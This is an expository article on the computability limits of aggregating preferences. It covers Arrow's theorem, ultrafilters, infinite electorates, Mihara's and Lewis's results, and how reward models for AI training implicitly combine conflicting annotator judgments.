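# Computability limits on aggregating human preferences into an AI objective

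## What does it mean for an algorithm to aggregate preferences?

Preference aggregation means combining many people's rankings of some options into one ranking. Elections, hiring committees and economists' comparisons of public policies all involve it. Social choice theory, the field that studies the problem, took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of aggregation meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. A much smaller literature, which began in the 1980s, also requires that a computer program be able to carry out the method. This requirement makes no difference for a committee of fixed size, but it starts to matter when the people whose preferences count form an endless or open-ended population, such as everyone who will ever live.

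Developers of AI systems face this problem because they train those systems on the judgments of people who disagree. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs by predicted human approval. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when annotators really disagree, this is no longer just statistical estimation. Fitting the model combines their conflicting judgments into one collective preference without showing how, which is why *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot". *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts instead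 from everyone the system will affect and treats the people who give feedback as stand-ins for that population, which has no obvious last member if it includes people not yet born.

### Arrow's conditions

In Arrow's framework, each individual ranks a set of *alternatives*, which can be candidates, policies, or the possible responses of a language model. Ties are allowed. A *profile* lists every individual's ranking, and a *social welfare function* is a rule that turns each profile into one social ranking. The rule has to work for every possible profile because its designer chooses it before learning anyone's preferences.

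The obvious candidate is majority voting on each pair of alternatives. It fails with three voters and three options:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three voters are choosing among options A, B and C. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. A should therefore rank above C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so an algorithm instructed to pick the best option can't find one, because whichever option it picks, two of the three voters prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

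Different methods of breaking a cycle can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which each of three methods picks a different option. Four voters rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle (A over B, by 12 to 11) and ranks B first, then C, then A.

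Arrow asked which methods could have certain properties, rather than testing methods one at a time. *Unanimity* requires that if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y. *Independence* requires that the social ranking of x and y depend only on how individuals rank x and y. A *dictator* is an individual whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every profile.

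Most voting methods break the independence condition, and two profiles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) show how. In the three-voter cycle above, the Borda count gives every option three points, so A and C tie. Suppose the voters' rankings are BAC, CAB and BCA instead. Voter 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. Yet C now has three points and A only two, because B's position in the rankings has changed.

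By Arrow's theorem, every social welfare function that satisfies Unanimity and Independence has a dictator if there are three or more alternatives and a finite number of individuals. (A rule that satisfies those two conditions is an *Arrovian rule* from here on.) The dictator need not hold any office or even know about the position, but the social ranking follows the dictator's preferences on every possible profile, including those in which everybody else disagrees. Equivalently, any method with Unanimity, Independence and no dictator will produce a cycle on some profile, just as majority voting does. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) develops this version of the result into a proof.

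In practice, people mostly respond by giving up Independence, and developers of reward models seem to have done so without deciding to. Halpern and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the developers know, for every pair of responses, what share of the population prefers each one, and can assign any score to any response. The most common kind of reward model then ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores, so the order of two responses can depend on which other responses were in the comparison set.

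### Programs and the halting problem

Whether a rule is computable depends on what counts as a program. The standard definition is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of instructions. Several other definitions from the same decade looked different but turned out to be equivalent, and mathematicians accept that they all capture what it means to carry out a procedure mechanically. The definition doesn't limit time or memory, so a rule that is uncomputable in this sense remains uncomputable on any faster computer of the same kind.

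A set of whole numbers is *computable* (called "recursive" in older papers) if some program, given any whole number, always stops and correctly answers whether the number is in the set. The even numbers and the primes are both computable. Some sets have a weaker property: a program can *list* their members, printing them in any order, perhaps forever. Every member eventually appears, but if a number hasn't appeared yet, the list doesn't show whether it will appear later or never. A set is computable exactly when one program can list its members and another can list all the whole numbers outside it.

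Some sets have a program that lists them but none that decides them. The usual example comes from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the argument. A program is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all programs. Let K be the set of numbers n such that program n eventually stops when it runs on the input n. A program can list K by running all the programs in rotation, each on its own number, a few steps at a time, and printing n when program n stops.

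Now suppose another program, with number d, stops on exactly the numbers outside K. If program d stops on input d, then d is in K by the definition of K, but program d stops only on numbers outside K. If it does not stop, then d is outside K, so program d must stop. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists. Hence no program decides K, because we could turn one that did into program d by making it loop forever instead of answering "yes".

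The result concerns a single program that handles every case. Many individual cases are easy, and others are hard for reasons that have little to do with computing. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop when it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody knew whether such a program would stop, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that it won't.

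### Fixed, growing and infinite electorates

With a fixed, finite set of voters and alternatives, every rule is computable. There are 13 ways to rank three alternatives when ties are allowed, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A social welfare function assigns one ranking to each profile, so a program can store these rankings in a table with 2,197 rows and compute the function by looking up the right row. This works for any fixed, finite number of voters and alternatives, though the table soon becomes impractically large (with 20 voters and three alternatives, it has about 1.9 × 10²² rows). Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, says social choice theorists had paid so little attention to computability because their usual assumptions guaranteed it.

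The argument proves only that a suitable program exists, even if nobody knows which one it is. For example, a rule written in 1950 might adopt voter 1's ranking if Fermat's last theorem is true and voter 2's if it is false. No one at the time could have said which of the two possible tables was correct, but the rule was still computable because one of them was.

When the number of voters is finite but has no upper limit, no finite table can cover electorates of every size. Election laws face this problem because a government doesn't know how many people will vote under them. Majority voting and the Borda count are still computable, since each is a short program that works for any number of ballots, but some other rules are not. Mihara credits the economist Jerry Kelly with examples from 1988. Another is the rule that, with n voters, adopts voter 1's ranking if n is in K and voter 2's if it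 isn't. For any particular n this rule is simple, since it just copies one voter's ranking. But no single program can execute it for every n, because one could use that program to decide K by giving it n ballots on which voters 1 and 2 disagree and checking whose ranking it adopts.

Nobody would want that rule, which was designed to be uncomputable. The theorems about infinite populations are more interesting because in them, uncomputability results from Arrow's own conditions, which people had independent reasons to like.

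An infinite electorate raises a difficulty of its own, which is that no program can read infinitely many ballots. It can, however, read a finite description of them. Number the voters 0, 1, 2 and so on. The instruction "divide the voter's number by two and answer yes if nothing is left over" picks out all the even-numbered voters, and a computer can store it in a few bytes. If the even-numbered voters prefer x to y and the odd-numbered ones prefer y to x, two such instructions fix the vote of the whole endless population on that pair. The even numbers may also stand for something. Mihara suggests coding facts about people into their numbers, so that, for instance, women's numbers begin with an even digit and men's with an odd one. The coalition of all women who will ever live then has a description one line long. (A coalition is simply any set of individuals.)

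Almost all coalitions lack a description like this, because there are more sets of whole numbers than there are programs. Mihara therefore requires a rule to handle only votes in which, for every pair of alternatives, a program can decide which side each person is on. A stricter restriction, allowing only coalitions that contain or leave out finitely many people, would exclude the set of even-numbered voters, which is easy to describe. Mihara's restriction does assume some pattern in how different people vote. Mihara defends this for people extending into the indefinite future by arguing that we are imagining their preferences, and that it is reasonable to ask that whatever we imagine be describable. That seems fair for a planner's model of future people, but less so if one thinks their actual preferences already exist and should be respected.

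A program can use a coalition's finite description to check whether any particular voter belongs to it, but it can't always answer questions about the coalition as a whole. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every such description, whether the coalition is finite.

### Why insist on computability?

Mihara's first argument for requiring a rule for combining preferences to be computable is practical. Nobody can systematically carry out an uncomputable rule, however precisely it is specified, and the rules people actually use are all algorithms. Arrow's own wording also supports the requirement, since he called a social welfare function a "process or rule" and elsewhere a "procedure". The normative argument is that an algorithm gives the same result whoever executes it and leaves the authority in charge no room for personal judgment, which makes computability a formal version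 of "due process".

For an AI system, the practical answer needs little defense, because a digital computer runs programs and any ranking it acts on is the output of one. The due-process argument looks weaker for an AI system than for a human official. A finished reward model returns the same score for the same input no matter who runs it, but its developers have already used a good deal of judgment in choosing the annotators and the training objective. Requiring the model to be computable doesn't remove that discretion.

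### Impossible, non-constructive, uncomputable, too slow

The claim that preferences "can't be aggregated" may mean four quite different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

An aggregation rule may be *impossible*, meaning that no function with the required properties exists. Arrow's theorem for finite electorates is a result of this kind. With three voters and three alternatives there are 13²¹⁹⁷ possible tables, and every one of them violates Unanimity, violates Independence or has a dictator, so more computing power would not help.

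A rule may have only a *non-constructive* existence proof, so that nobody can exhibit an example. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that infinite electorates have Arrovian rules without a dictator. Eastaugh (2023) explains in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* that Fishburn's result, when it covers every infinite electorate and every coalition, is equivalent to the existence of free ultrafilters. A free ultrafilter sorts all coalitions consistently into "large" and "small" so that no finite one is large. Proving that free ultrafilters exist requires adding the axiom of choice, or something like it, to the standard axioms of set theory. The axiom of choice allows infinitely many selections without giving any method for making them.

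Something is *uncomputable* if no program can compute it, even if its definition is explicit. The set K, for example, can be defined in one sentence, but no program can decide what belongs to it. *Arrow’s Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* (Mihara 1999) gives the clearest case in social choice. It considers only coalitions that a program can decide and defines a specific Arrovian rule with no dictator, which answers the complaint about missing examples. But executing the rule requires repeatedly determining whether certain sets are finite, which no program can do in general.

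A rule may also be computable but *too slow*. A program for it exists and would eventually give the right answer, but too late to be useful. For example, one could check Arrow's theorem for three voters by going through all 13²¹⁹⁷ tables, a number with 2,448 digits. The program is easy to write and would stop after finitely many steps, but no machine will ever finish running it. Eastaugh assigns this kind of question to computational social choice, a large and active field, and places Mihara's work under computability theory. Better hardware or a faster algorithm can sometimes fix slowness, but neither helps with the other three complaints.

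Wording in recent papers can obscure these distinctions. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, use "incomputability" to cover unprovable statements, undecidable problems and logical paradoxes, and they include the ordinary finite version of Arrow's theorem. Their usage reflects a real structural parallel with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but it will mislead a reader who takes the word in Turing's sense, because every rule for a finite electorate can be computed from a table. Hall (2023) states in the abstract of *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, a survey of Mihara's work, that only dictatorial voting systems are in any sense computable. This holds for Arrovian rules with infinitely many voters, but not for all voting systems, since majority voting between two options is easy to compute for a finite electorate.

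## How does an infinite population escape Arrow's theorem?

Fishburn proved in 1970 that infinite electorates have Arrovian rules without a dictator when the number of alternatives is finite and at least three. He gave every coalition a weight of 0 or 1. The whole population has weight 1, each individual has weight 0, and the weights of two coalitions with no member in common add up. Eastaugh notes that Julian Blau apparently knew the result by 1960 but never published a proof. Litak (2018), in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy*, points out that Fishburn's four-page note was mainly a short new proof of Arrow's theorem, with the infinite case at the end and no discussion of who the infinitely many voters might be.

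Two years later, Kirman and Sondermann (1972) showed in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* that a similar sorting of coalitions underlies every Arrovian rule, whether the population is finite or infinite. The idea may be older, since Bernard Monjardet, cited in *Judgment Aggregators and Boolean Algebra Homomorphisms*, has argued that Guilbaud used it implicitly around the time of Arrow's book.

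### Decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter

A coalition is *decisive* if society prefers x to y whenever all its members do, for every pair of alternatives and whatever everyone else wants. A dictator is a decisive coalition of one. According to the Kirman–Sondermann theorem, the decisive coalitions of an Arrovian rule always form an *ultrafilter*, which is a family of "large" coalitions with four properties:

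- The whole population is large and the empty coalition is not.
- Any coalition that contains a large one is large.
- If two coalitions are large, so is their overlap, meaning the people who belong to both.
- For every coalition, either it or its complement (everybody else) is large.

Ordinary majorities fail the overlap condition. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, voters 1 and 3 form a majority for A over B, and voters 1 and 2 form a majority for B over C. Only voter 1 belongs to both, so only voter 1 is sure to prefer A to C, and one voter is not a majority. The family of all coalitions that include voter 1 does meet all four conditions. Mathematicians call an ultrafilter *principal* if its large coalitions are exactly those that include one particular individual, and *free* if no finite coalition is large.

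The proof, slightly shortened from Eastaugh's, first shows that a coalition that prevails once against everyone else always prevails. Suppose that in some profile all members of a coalition C prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and society ranks x above y. By Independence, society does the same in every profile with those preferences between x and y. Now let the members of C rank x above y above a third alternative z, while everyone else ranks y above z above x. Society ranks x above y, because C prevails on that pair, and y above z, by Unanimity. It therefore ranks x above z, although only the members of C prefer x to z. Similar profiles show that C also prevails on every other pair.

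C also prevails when the others don't all oppose it. Suppose its members rank x above z above y, and everyone else puts z first and then orders x and y however they like. Society ranks x above z, since everyone outside C again opposes it, and z above y by Unanimity. Society therefore ranks x above y regardless of how the outsiders order those two, so C is decisive.

The four conditions now follow quickly. The whole population is decisive by Unanimity. The empty coalition can't be, since it would force x above y even when everyone prefers y. A coalition that contains a decisive one is decisive by definition. For overlaps, suppose that coalitions A and B are both decisive, and consider this profile:

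| Individuals | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both A and B | z | x | y |
| In A only | x | y | z |
| In B only | y | z | x |
| In neither | y | x | z |

Everyone in A prefers x to y and everyone in B prefers z to x, so society ranks z above x above y. But the people who prefer z to y are exactly those in both coalitions, and they have prevailed against everyone else. The overlap is therefore decisive. (The top three rows are Condorcet's cycle again.)

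To show that either C or its complement is decisive, suppose the members of C rank y above z above x and everyone else ranks x above y above z. By unanimity, society ranks y above z. If society also ranks y above x, C gets its way on that pair against everyone else's opposition. If it doesn't, society ranks x at least level with y and therefore above z, which only the people outside C wanted. In either case, the group that gets its way over the other's opposition is decisive.

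### One dictator, or none

Arrow's theorem follows. If nobody in a population of n people is a dictator, then no single person is a large coalition, so for each person the coalition of everybody else is large. If we take the overlap of these n coalitions one at a time, the result is large at every step. But the final overlap contains nobody, and the empty coalition is not large, so somebody must be a dictator. In other words, every ultrafilter on a finite set is principal.

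With infinitely many people, the same argument never reaches a contradiction. After a million steps, a million people have been removed but infinitely many remain, and the overlap condition covers only finitely many steps. The argument does prove that, without a dictator, every *cofinite* coalition (one that leaves out only finitely many people) is decisive. So Arrow's demand that no individual dictate also prevents any billion individuals from dictating together. Eastaugh adds that no stronger safeguard of this kind is possible, and likens this one to majority rule, because a cofinite coalition is clearly a majority of an infinite society.

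To prove Fishburn's theorem, one builds the rule from a free ultrafilter. Society ranks x at least as high as y exactly when the coalition of people who do so is large, meaning that it belongs to the ultrafilter. If society ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then two large coalitions hold those views, and everyone in their overlap ranks x at least as high as z. The overlap is large, so the full coalition that ranks x at least as high as z is large too, and the social ranking is transitive. The ranking also compares every pair, because if the coalition that ranks x at least as high as y isn't large, its complement is, and everyone in the complement strictly prefers y.

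Unanimity holds because the empty coalition isn't large, and Independence holds because the rule's ranking of x and y depends only on the votes on those two. There is no dictator, since a cofinite coalition overrules any individual who disagrees with everyone else.

With three alternatives, a profile divides the population into at most 13 blocs, one for each possible ranking. Exactly one bloc is large under the ultrafilter, and society adopts that bloc's whole ranking regardless of the other blocs, so this rule never produces a cycle. Under majority voting, by contrast, any two of Condorcet's three blocs can outvote the third. An ultrafilter also works for panels whose members each sort a finite set of objects into categories. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) uses one to show that a known impossibility theorem for such panels holds only if the panel is finite.

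An ultrafilter doesn't always determine the whole rule, though. If a large coalition is indifferent between x and y, the rule just described declares a tie. *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras* (Mihara, 1997) also describes hierarchies of ultrafilters, in which the second breaks ties left by the first, the third breaks any that remain, and so on.

### Even and odd voters

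Suppose again that the even-numbered individuals prefer x to y and the odd-numbered ones prefer y to x. One of these two coalitions has to be large, but the votes don't determine which. If the even numbers are large in one free ultrafilter, swapping each even number with the odd number after it gives another free ultrafilter in which the odd numbers are large, and the two give opposite results.

The same arbitrariness worries philosophers who study lotteries on the whole numbers. Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, discusses a theory by Wenmackers and Horsten in which a free ultrafilter determines the probability that the winning ticket falls in any set. Wenmackers and Horsten reply that a different ultrafilter would change those probabilities only by infinitesimal amounts, and they too use the odd and even numbers as their example. That reply does not help in voting,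 where changing the ultrafilter can reverse the social preference.

One choice isn't enough, either. If the even numbers are large, then either the multiples of four or the other even numbers are large, and the large half can be divided again in the same way. Each division produces a decisive coalition half as dense as the one before. After twenty divisions, about one individual in a million belongs to a coalition that can overrule everyone else. Kirman and Sondermann proved a similar result for a continuum of individuals, where each coalition has a measurable share of the population and each individual's share is zero. There are always decisive coalitions with arbitrarily small shares. They called the limit of these shrinking coalitions an "invisible dictator".

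No one in the population is a dictator. The coalition of everyone except any one person is cofinite and therefore decisive, so no one belongs to every decisive coalition. Mathematicians can still add a dictator as an ideal voter. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (Menon, 2016) describes the construction, called the Stone–Čech compactification, which enlarges the set of voters until it has one point for every ultrafilter. Each principal ultrafilter corresponds to a real voter, and each free ultrafilter corresponds to an ideal voter whose preferences are a limit of real voters' preferences. Every Arrovian rule has a dictator in this enlarged electorate.

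There are 2^(2^ℵ₀) ideal voters, far more than there are real numbers (ℵ₀ is the number of whole numbers). Menon observes that renumbering the actual voters cannot turn every one of these ultrafilters into every other, because there are too few ways to renumber them. The arbitrariness therefore doesn't come only from the choice of who gets an even number.

Kirman and Sondermann concluded that Fishburn's escape was an illusion. They compared it with Robert Aumann's work on markets with a continuum of traders, whose results hold approximately for large finite markets. Fishburn's theorem doesn't carry over to large finite societies in this way, because any Arrovian rule for a finite society has a dictator, however large the society. Litak turns this comparison into a general test, the "Hildenbrand criterion", which says that an infinite model in economics should be judged by what we can learn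 from it about large finite cases.

That seems a conclusive objection to treating Fishburn's theorem as an approximation for a very large electorate. It is weaker if the population really is infinite, because then the infinite case is the one that matters. Litak applies the criterion to endless futures too, arguing that even there a result should correspond to some method people could use. In 1995, Luc Lauwers and Luc Van Liedekerke raised an objection that doesn't depend on the population being finite. They argued that a rule for combining preferences should pick out what holds for almost all individuals, but an ultrafilter also accepts what holds for only a fraction of them.

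### Treating voters alike

A rule is *anonymous* if its result doesn't depend on who holds which preferences. This is a stronger condition than having no dictator. Suppose even-numbered voters prefer x and odd-numbered voters prefer y. If each even-numbered voter trades preferences with the next odd-numbered one, half still prefer x and half y, but the social preference reverses. Mihara shows that no Arrovian rule on an infinite population is anonymous when all coalitions are allowed, because any infinite set splits into two parts of equal size.

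If finitely many voters exchange preferences, the outcome of a rule built from a free ultrafilter in the way described above doesn't change. The voters not involved form a cofinite coalition and vote as before, so whichever bloc was large still is. Mihara remarks that every non-dictatorial Arrovian rule has this weaker kind of anonymity, but that claim is slightly too strong. A hierarchy with a free ultrafilter at the top and voter 1 as the tie-breaker has no dictator. Yet if voters 1 and 2 disagree about x and y and everyone else is indifferent between them, swapping those two voters' preferences reverses the outcome. Apart from such tie-breakers, the unequal treatment is between infinite coalitions, not between individuals.

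Whether full anonymity fails depends on which coalitions can turn up in a vote. Thomas Armstrong made it possible to study this in *Arrow's theorem with restricted coalition algebras* (1980). Instead of allowing every coalition, Armstrong starts with a family of "observable" ones, which must include the whole population, the complement of each of its members, and the union and overlap of any two. A profile is admissible if, for every pair x and y, the coalition that prefers x to y belongs to the family. The decisive coalitions within the family still form an ultrafilter on it, and any ultrafilter on the family still gives an Arrovian rule. (Armstrong (1985), in *Precisely dictatorial social welfare functions*, corrected an error in the original statement.)

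The family of coalitions must not be too small. If it contains only the whole population and the empty coalition, every admissible vote is unanimous, so everybody is, absurdly, a dictator. Requiring the family to contain every one-person coalition avoids this. The computability results use the family of all computable coalitions. Mihara proved that no program can carry out an Arrovian rule on this family without a dictator.

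Mihara determined exactly when anonymity conflicts with Arrow's conditions in Armstrong's setting. For an infinite population, no rule satisfies Unanimity, Independence and Anonymity if the family of coalitions contains one that is the same size as its complement. If the family contains no such coalition, an anonymous rule exists, and it sides with the larger of a coalition and its complement. One example is the family of all finite and cofinite coalitions, where all but finitely many people agree on each pair of alternatives and the rule adopts their view.

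This exception helps little, because a planner who sees only such lopsided votes has little need for a theory of social choice. The sets of even and odd numbers are both computable, so anonymity also fails on the family used in the computability results.

### Individuals as states of the world

These objections assume that the individuals are people. Brunner and Mihara (2000), in *Arrow's Theorem, Weglorz' Models and the Axiom of Choice*, list other readings, in which the infinite society may consist of future generations, finitely many people who live on indefinitely, or finitely many people who face infinitely many possible states of the world. Mihara prefers the states-of-the-world reading and uses it to defend Arrovian rules against the charge that small coalitions dictate. On this reading, an "individual" is a person in a particular state, and society has to choose before anyone knows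 which state is true. A rule that follows a small decisive coalition may therefore just be disregarding unlikely states.

Litak finds it hard to see people from different generations, or from different possible states, as one electorate, and considers even the word "dictatorship" out of place there. The defense also has a problem on its own terms, because the rule can disregard states that are likely to occur. Suppose the states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first ten have a combined probability above 99.9 percent, but the rule disregards them because they contain only finitely many individuals, and a free ultrafilter never counts a finite set as large.

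A further difficulty is that the number of real people is finite. If we group the individuals by person, so that each group consists of one person's counterparts in all the states, exactly one of these finitely many groups is large. Whenever that person prefers x to y in every state, society does too, whatever the other people want. That person is very close to being the dictator that the infinite population was meant to remove. The same reasoning applies to finitely many people who live forever, with moments in place of states, but not to an endless succession of different people. Mihara suggests that such a rule might be one component of a more appealing "superrule", and so concedes that it would not be a good way to make decisions by itself.

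### Fishburn's theorem and the axiom of choice

Fishburn used Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, to show that free ultrafilters exist. The construction starts by declaring every cofinite coalition large. Coalitions that are infinite and have an infinite complement, such as the even numbers, are still undecided. One can settle any one of these either way, work out the consequences, and move on to another that is still open. But there are more coalitions than whole numbers, so no step-by-step procedure gets through them all, and no general rule is known for choosing between a coalition and its complement. Zorn's lemma guarantees that a completed family exists but does not provide one.

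Every proof of Fishburn's theorem needs some assumption of this sort, because the theorem implies that free ultrafilters exist, which the standard axioms alone can't prove. Eastaugh observes that the Kirman–Sondermann argument, which turns any non-dictatorial Arrovian rule into a free ultrafilter, doesn't need the axiom of choice. Constructing such a rule from a given free ultrafilter doesn't need it either.

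The statement that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter is strictly weaker than the axiom of choice. Brunner and Mihara call a population "Arrow finite" if Arrow's impossibility holds for it, meaning that every Arrovian rule on it has a dictator. With the axiom of choice, only finite populations are Arrow finite. Without the axiom, it is consistent that some infinite populations are too.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. Most of their mathematics needs only the axiom of dependent choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices where each may depend on the earlier ones. That axiom is too weak to prove that a free ultrafilter on the whole numbers exists. Litak would accept only principles compatible with both the axiom of choice and a rival, the axiom of determinacy, under which one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain kind. This excludes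 free ultrafilters on the whole numbers, because determinacy implies that none exist.

Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, agree that economists should use as little of the axiom of choice as possible, but doubt that this test picks out the right objects. Both axioms imply that there is a free ultrafilter on a set of the smallest uncountable size, so such an ultrafilter passes the test, although it looks no more suitable for economics than one on the whole numbers. Fatalini and Serafin propose comparing how much choice different objects need. An Arrovian rule without a dictator for a countable population needs strictly more than a ranking of infinite welfare streams that respects the Pareto principle and is unaffected when finitely many people swap places.

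These results concern populations in which every coalition is observable. In Armstrong's setting, if the observable coalitions form a countable family, as the computable coalitions do, much weaker axioms are enough to prove that a non-dictatorial rule exists.

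## What did Alain Lewis prove in 1988?

Nobody can prove from ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, that every Arrovian rule for an infinite population has a dictator. Such a proof would still work with the axiom of choice added, and it would then contradict Fishburn's theorem. So an infinite version of Arrow's theorem has to leave out some of the rules, profiles or coalitions. The mathematical economist Alain Lewis proposed leaving out whatever a program can't handle. In *An infinite version of Arrow's theorem in the effective setting* (1988), he asked whether there are infinite versions of the theorem that hold "absolutely within ZF" and let an algorithm identify the dictators.

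Lewis's article is available only to the journal's subscribers, so the following account of its main theorem relies on summaries by Mihara and Eastaugh, who both discuss it as a forerunner of their own results.

### Which profiles and coalitions count

The voters in Lewis's framework are the whole numbers. There are at least three alternatives, possibly an infinite list of them. A profile must be computable, meaning that a single program can take any voter and any two alternatives and report how that voter ranks them. A coalition needs only a program that lists its members. The social welfare function must also be computable.

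Mihara later used the same voters but set a looser condition on profiles, requiring a program for each pair of alternatives instead of one program for all pairs. The two conditions are equivalent if there are finitely many alternatives, because finitely many programs can be combined into one. They differ when there are infinitely many. Suppose all voters share the same ranking of infinitely many alternatives, and no program can compute that ranking. The vote on any single pair is unanimous, so a trivial program can report it, and the profile meets Mihara's condition but not Lewis's.

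Lewis allows a wider range of coalitions, which would include the set K from the halting problem, a set that a program can list but not decide. K could never be exactly the set of people who prefer x to y in a computable profile, because the program for the profile would then decide K. But coalitions of this kind can arise when a question involves infinitely many alternatives. One example is the set of voters who prefer some alternative to x. A program can search the alternatives and list a voter once it finds one the voter prefers to x, but if the voter's favourite is x, the search never ends.

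Armstrong's framework requires the family of coalitions to be closed under taking complements. Lewis's family isn't, because a program can list K but no program can list K's complement. Mihara's computable coalitions avoid this problem.

### A dictator for each profile

According to Eastaugh, Lewis showed that if a social welfare function in this framework is computable, then for each profile there is an individual whose strict preferences society follows in that profile. This individual may differ between profiles, whereas Arrow's theorem concludes that society follows the same individual's strict preferences in every profile. Eastaugh therefore calls Lewis's result a weak version of Arrow's theorem, and Mihara says Lewis uses "dictator" in a much weaker sense than Arrow's.

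Suppose there are three alternatives and an Arrovian rule without a dictator. The rule's decisive coalitions form a free ultrafilter, so in any profile exactly one bloc of voters with the same ranking is decisive. If no bloc were decisive, the complements of all the blocs would be, and so would their intersection. That intersection is empty because every voter belongs to some bloc, and an empty coalition can't be decisive. Two blocs can't both be decisive, because they have no members in common.

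Everyone in the large bloc has the same ranking, and the bloc is decisive, so society follows each member's strict preferences. Each member is therefore a dictator in Lewis's sense. The bloc is infinite, so the profile has infinitely many such dictators.

None of Lewis's dictators is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Suppose the even-numbered voters rank the options ABC, the odd-numbered voters rank them CBA, and the even-numbered voters form a large coalition under the ultrafilter. Society then ranks the options ABC, and voter 0 is one of Lewis's dictators. If voter 0 switches to CBA and no one else changes their ranking, the remaining even-numbered voters are still a large coalition. Society still ranks the options ABC, so voter 0 is no longer one of Lewis's dictators.

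This argument doesn't use computability, and it works for any finite number of alternatives and any Arrovian rule, including the uncomputable ones that Fishburn's theorem provides. So when there are finitely many alternatives, Lewis's conclusion follows from Arrow's two conditions alone, and it holds both for dictatorships and for the rules that were supposed to avoid dictatorship. The word "dictator" also means much less here, since everybody who voted for the winner in a majority vote between two options would count as one.

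### Infinitely many alternatives

The argument fails if the list of alternatives is endless, because the profile may then divide the voters into infinitely many blocs, none of them large. For example, call the alternatives 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each voter rank them in numerical order except for one swapped pair:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 | **1, 0**, 2, 3, 4, 5, ... |
| 1 | 0, 1, **3, 2**, 4, 5, ... |
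| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, **5, 4**, ... |
| n | numerical order, with 2n and 2n + 1 swapped |

This profile is easily computable. On any pair of alternatives, at most one voter departs from numerical order. Under an Arrovian rule without a dictator, all the voters except any one of them form a decisive coalition, so society ranks the alternatives in numerical order. But every voter disagrees with that order on one pair, where society overrules them, so nobody in this profile is a dictator even in Lewis's sense.

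Therefore, if an Arrovian rule for an infinite list of alternatives has one of Lewis's dictators in every computable profile, it also has a dictator in Arrow's sense. Mihara's and Eastaugh's summaries treat the finite and infinite cases together, but the criticism that Lewis's conclusion is too weak applies only to the finite case. In the infinite case, the conclusion is as strong as Arrow's if the rule satisfies Unanimity and Independence.

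That proviso matters because Mihara also criticizes Lewis for presenting the result without referring to either condition. Mihara supposes that this was an oversight. It must have been, since the result is false without them. A rule that always declares all alternatives tied is computable and satisfies Independence but not Unanimity. If everyone has strict preferences, it follows nobody's. Independence is needed too. A rule that ranks three alternatives by the Borda count of the first three voters and ignores the rest is computable and satisfies Unanimity. But if those three voters form Condorcet's cycle and everyone else votes like the first of them, the result is a three-way tie, which again follows nobody's strict preferences.

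### Can an algorithm find the dictator?

Lewis also wanted an algorithm to identify the dictators. This is fairly easy for a computable Arrovian rule. Suppose the rule has a dictator in Arrow's sense and a program computes the social preference between x and y. One can run the program first on a profile in which only voter 0 prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, then on one in which only voters 0 and 1 prefer x, then voters 0, 1 and 2, and so on. Society prefers x only once the dictator is added to the group, so the last voter added when society first prefers x is the dictator.

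If there are finitely many alternatives, a program can also easily find one of Lewis's dictators for a single profile. It computes the social ranking, then goes through the voters until it reaches one whose strict preferences agree with that ranking. The search stops because such a voter exists. This method doesn't work with infinitely many alternatives, because confirming that a voter agrees with the social ranking could require checking infinitely many pairs of alternatives.

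Both searches are certain to end, but nobody can say in advance how long they will take. Lewis made a stronger claim in *An infinite version of Arrow's theorem in the effective setting* about a society that is "fully recursive" over the algebraic integers of a number field. He claimed that a "primitive recursive" algorithm, in which every loop has a limit fixed before the loop starts, determines the dictators of such a society. Algebraic integers generalise the whole numbers and include, for example, the numbers of the form a + b√2 with a and b whole. Mihara's and Eastaugh's summaries leave this case out.

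### From individual choice to voting

Lewis's work on voting grew out of a problem about individual choice. In 1974 Gerald Kramer showed that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't pick the best option from every finite menu if there are infinitely many options to tell apart. Such a machine is much weaker than a Turing machine. Lewis's *Recursive Rational Choice* (1981) extended the negative result to Turing machines and to options that form a continuum, such as bundles of goods in varying amounts.

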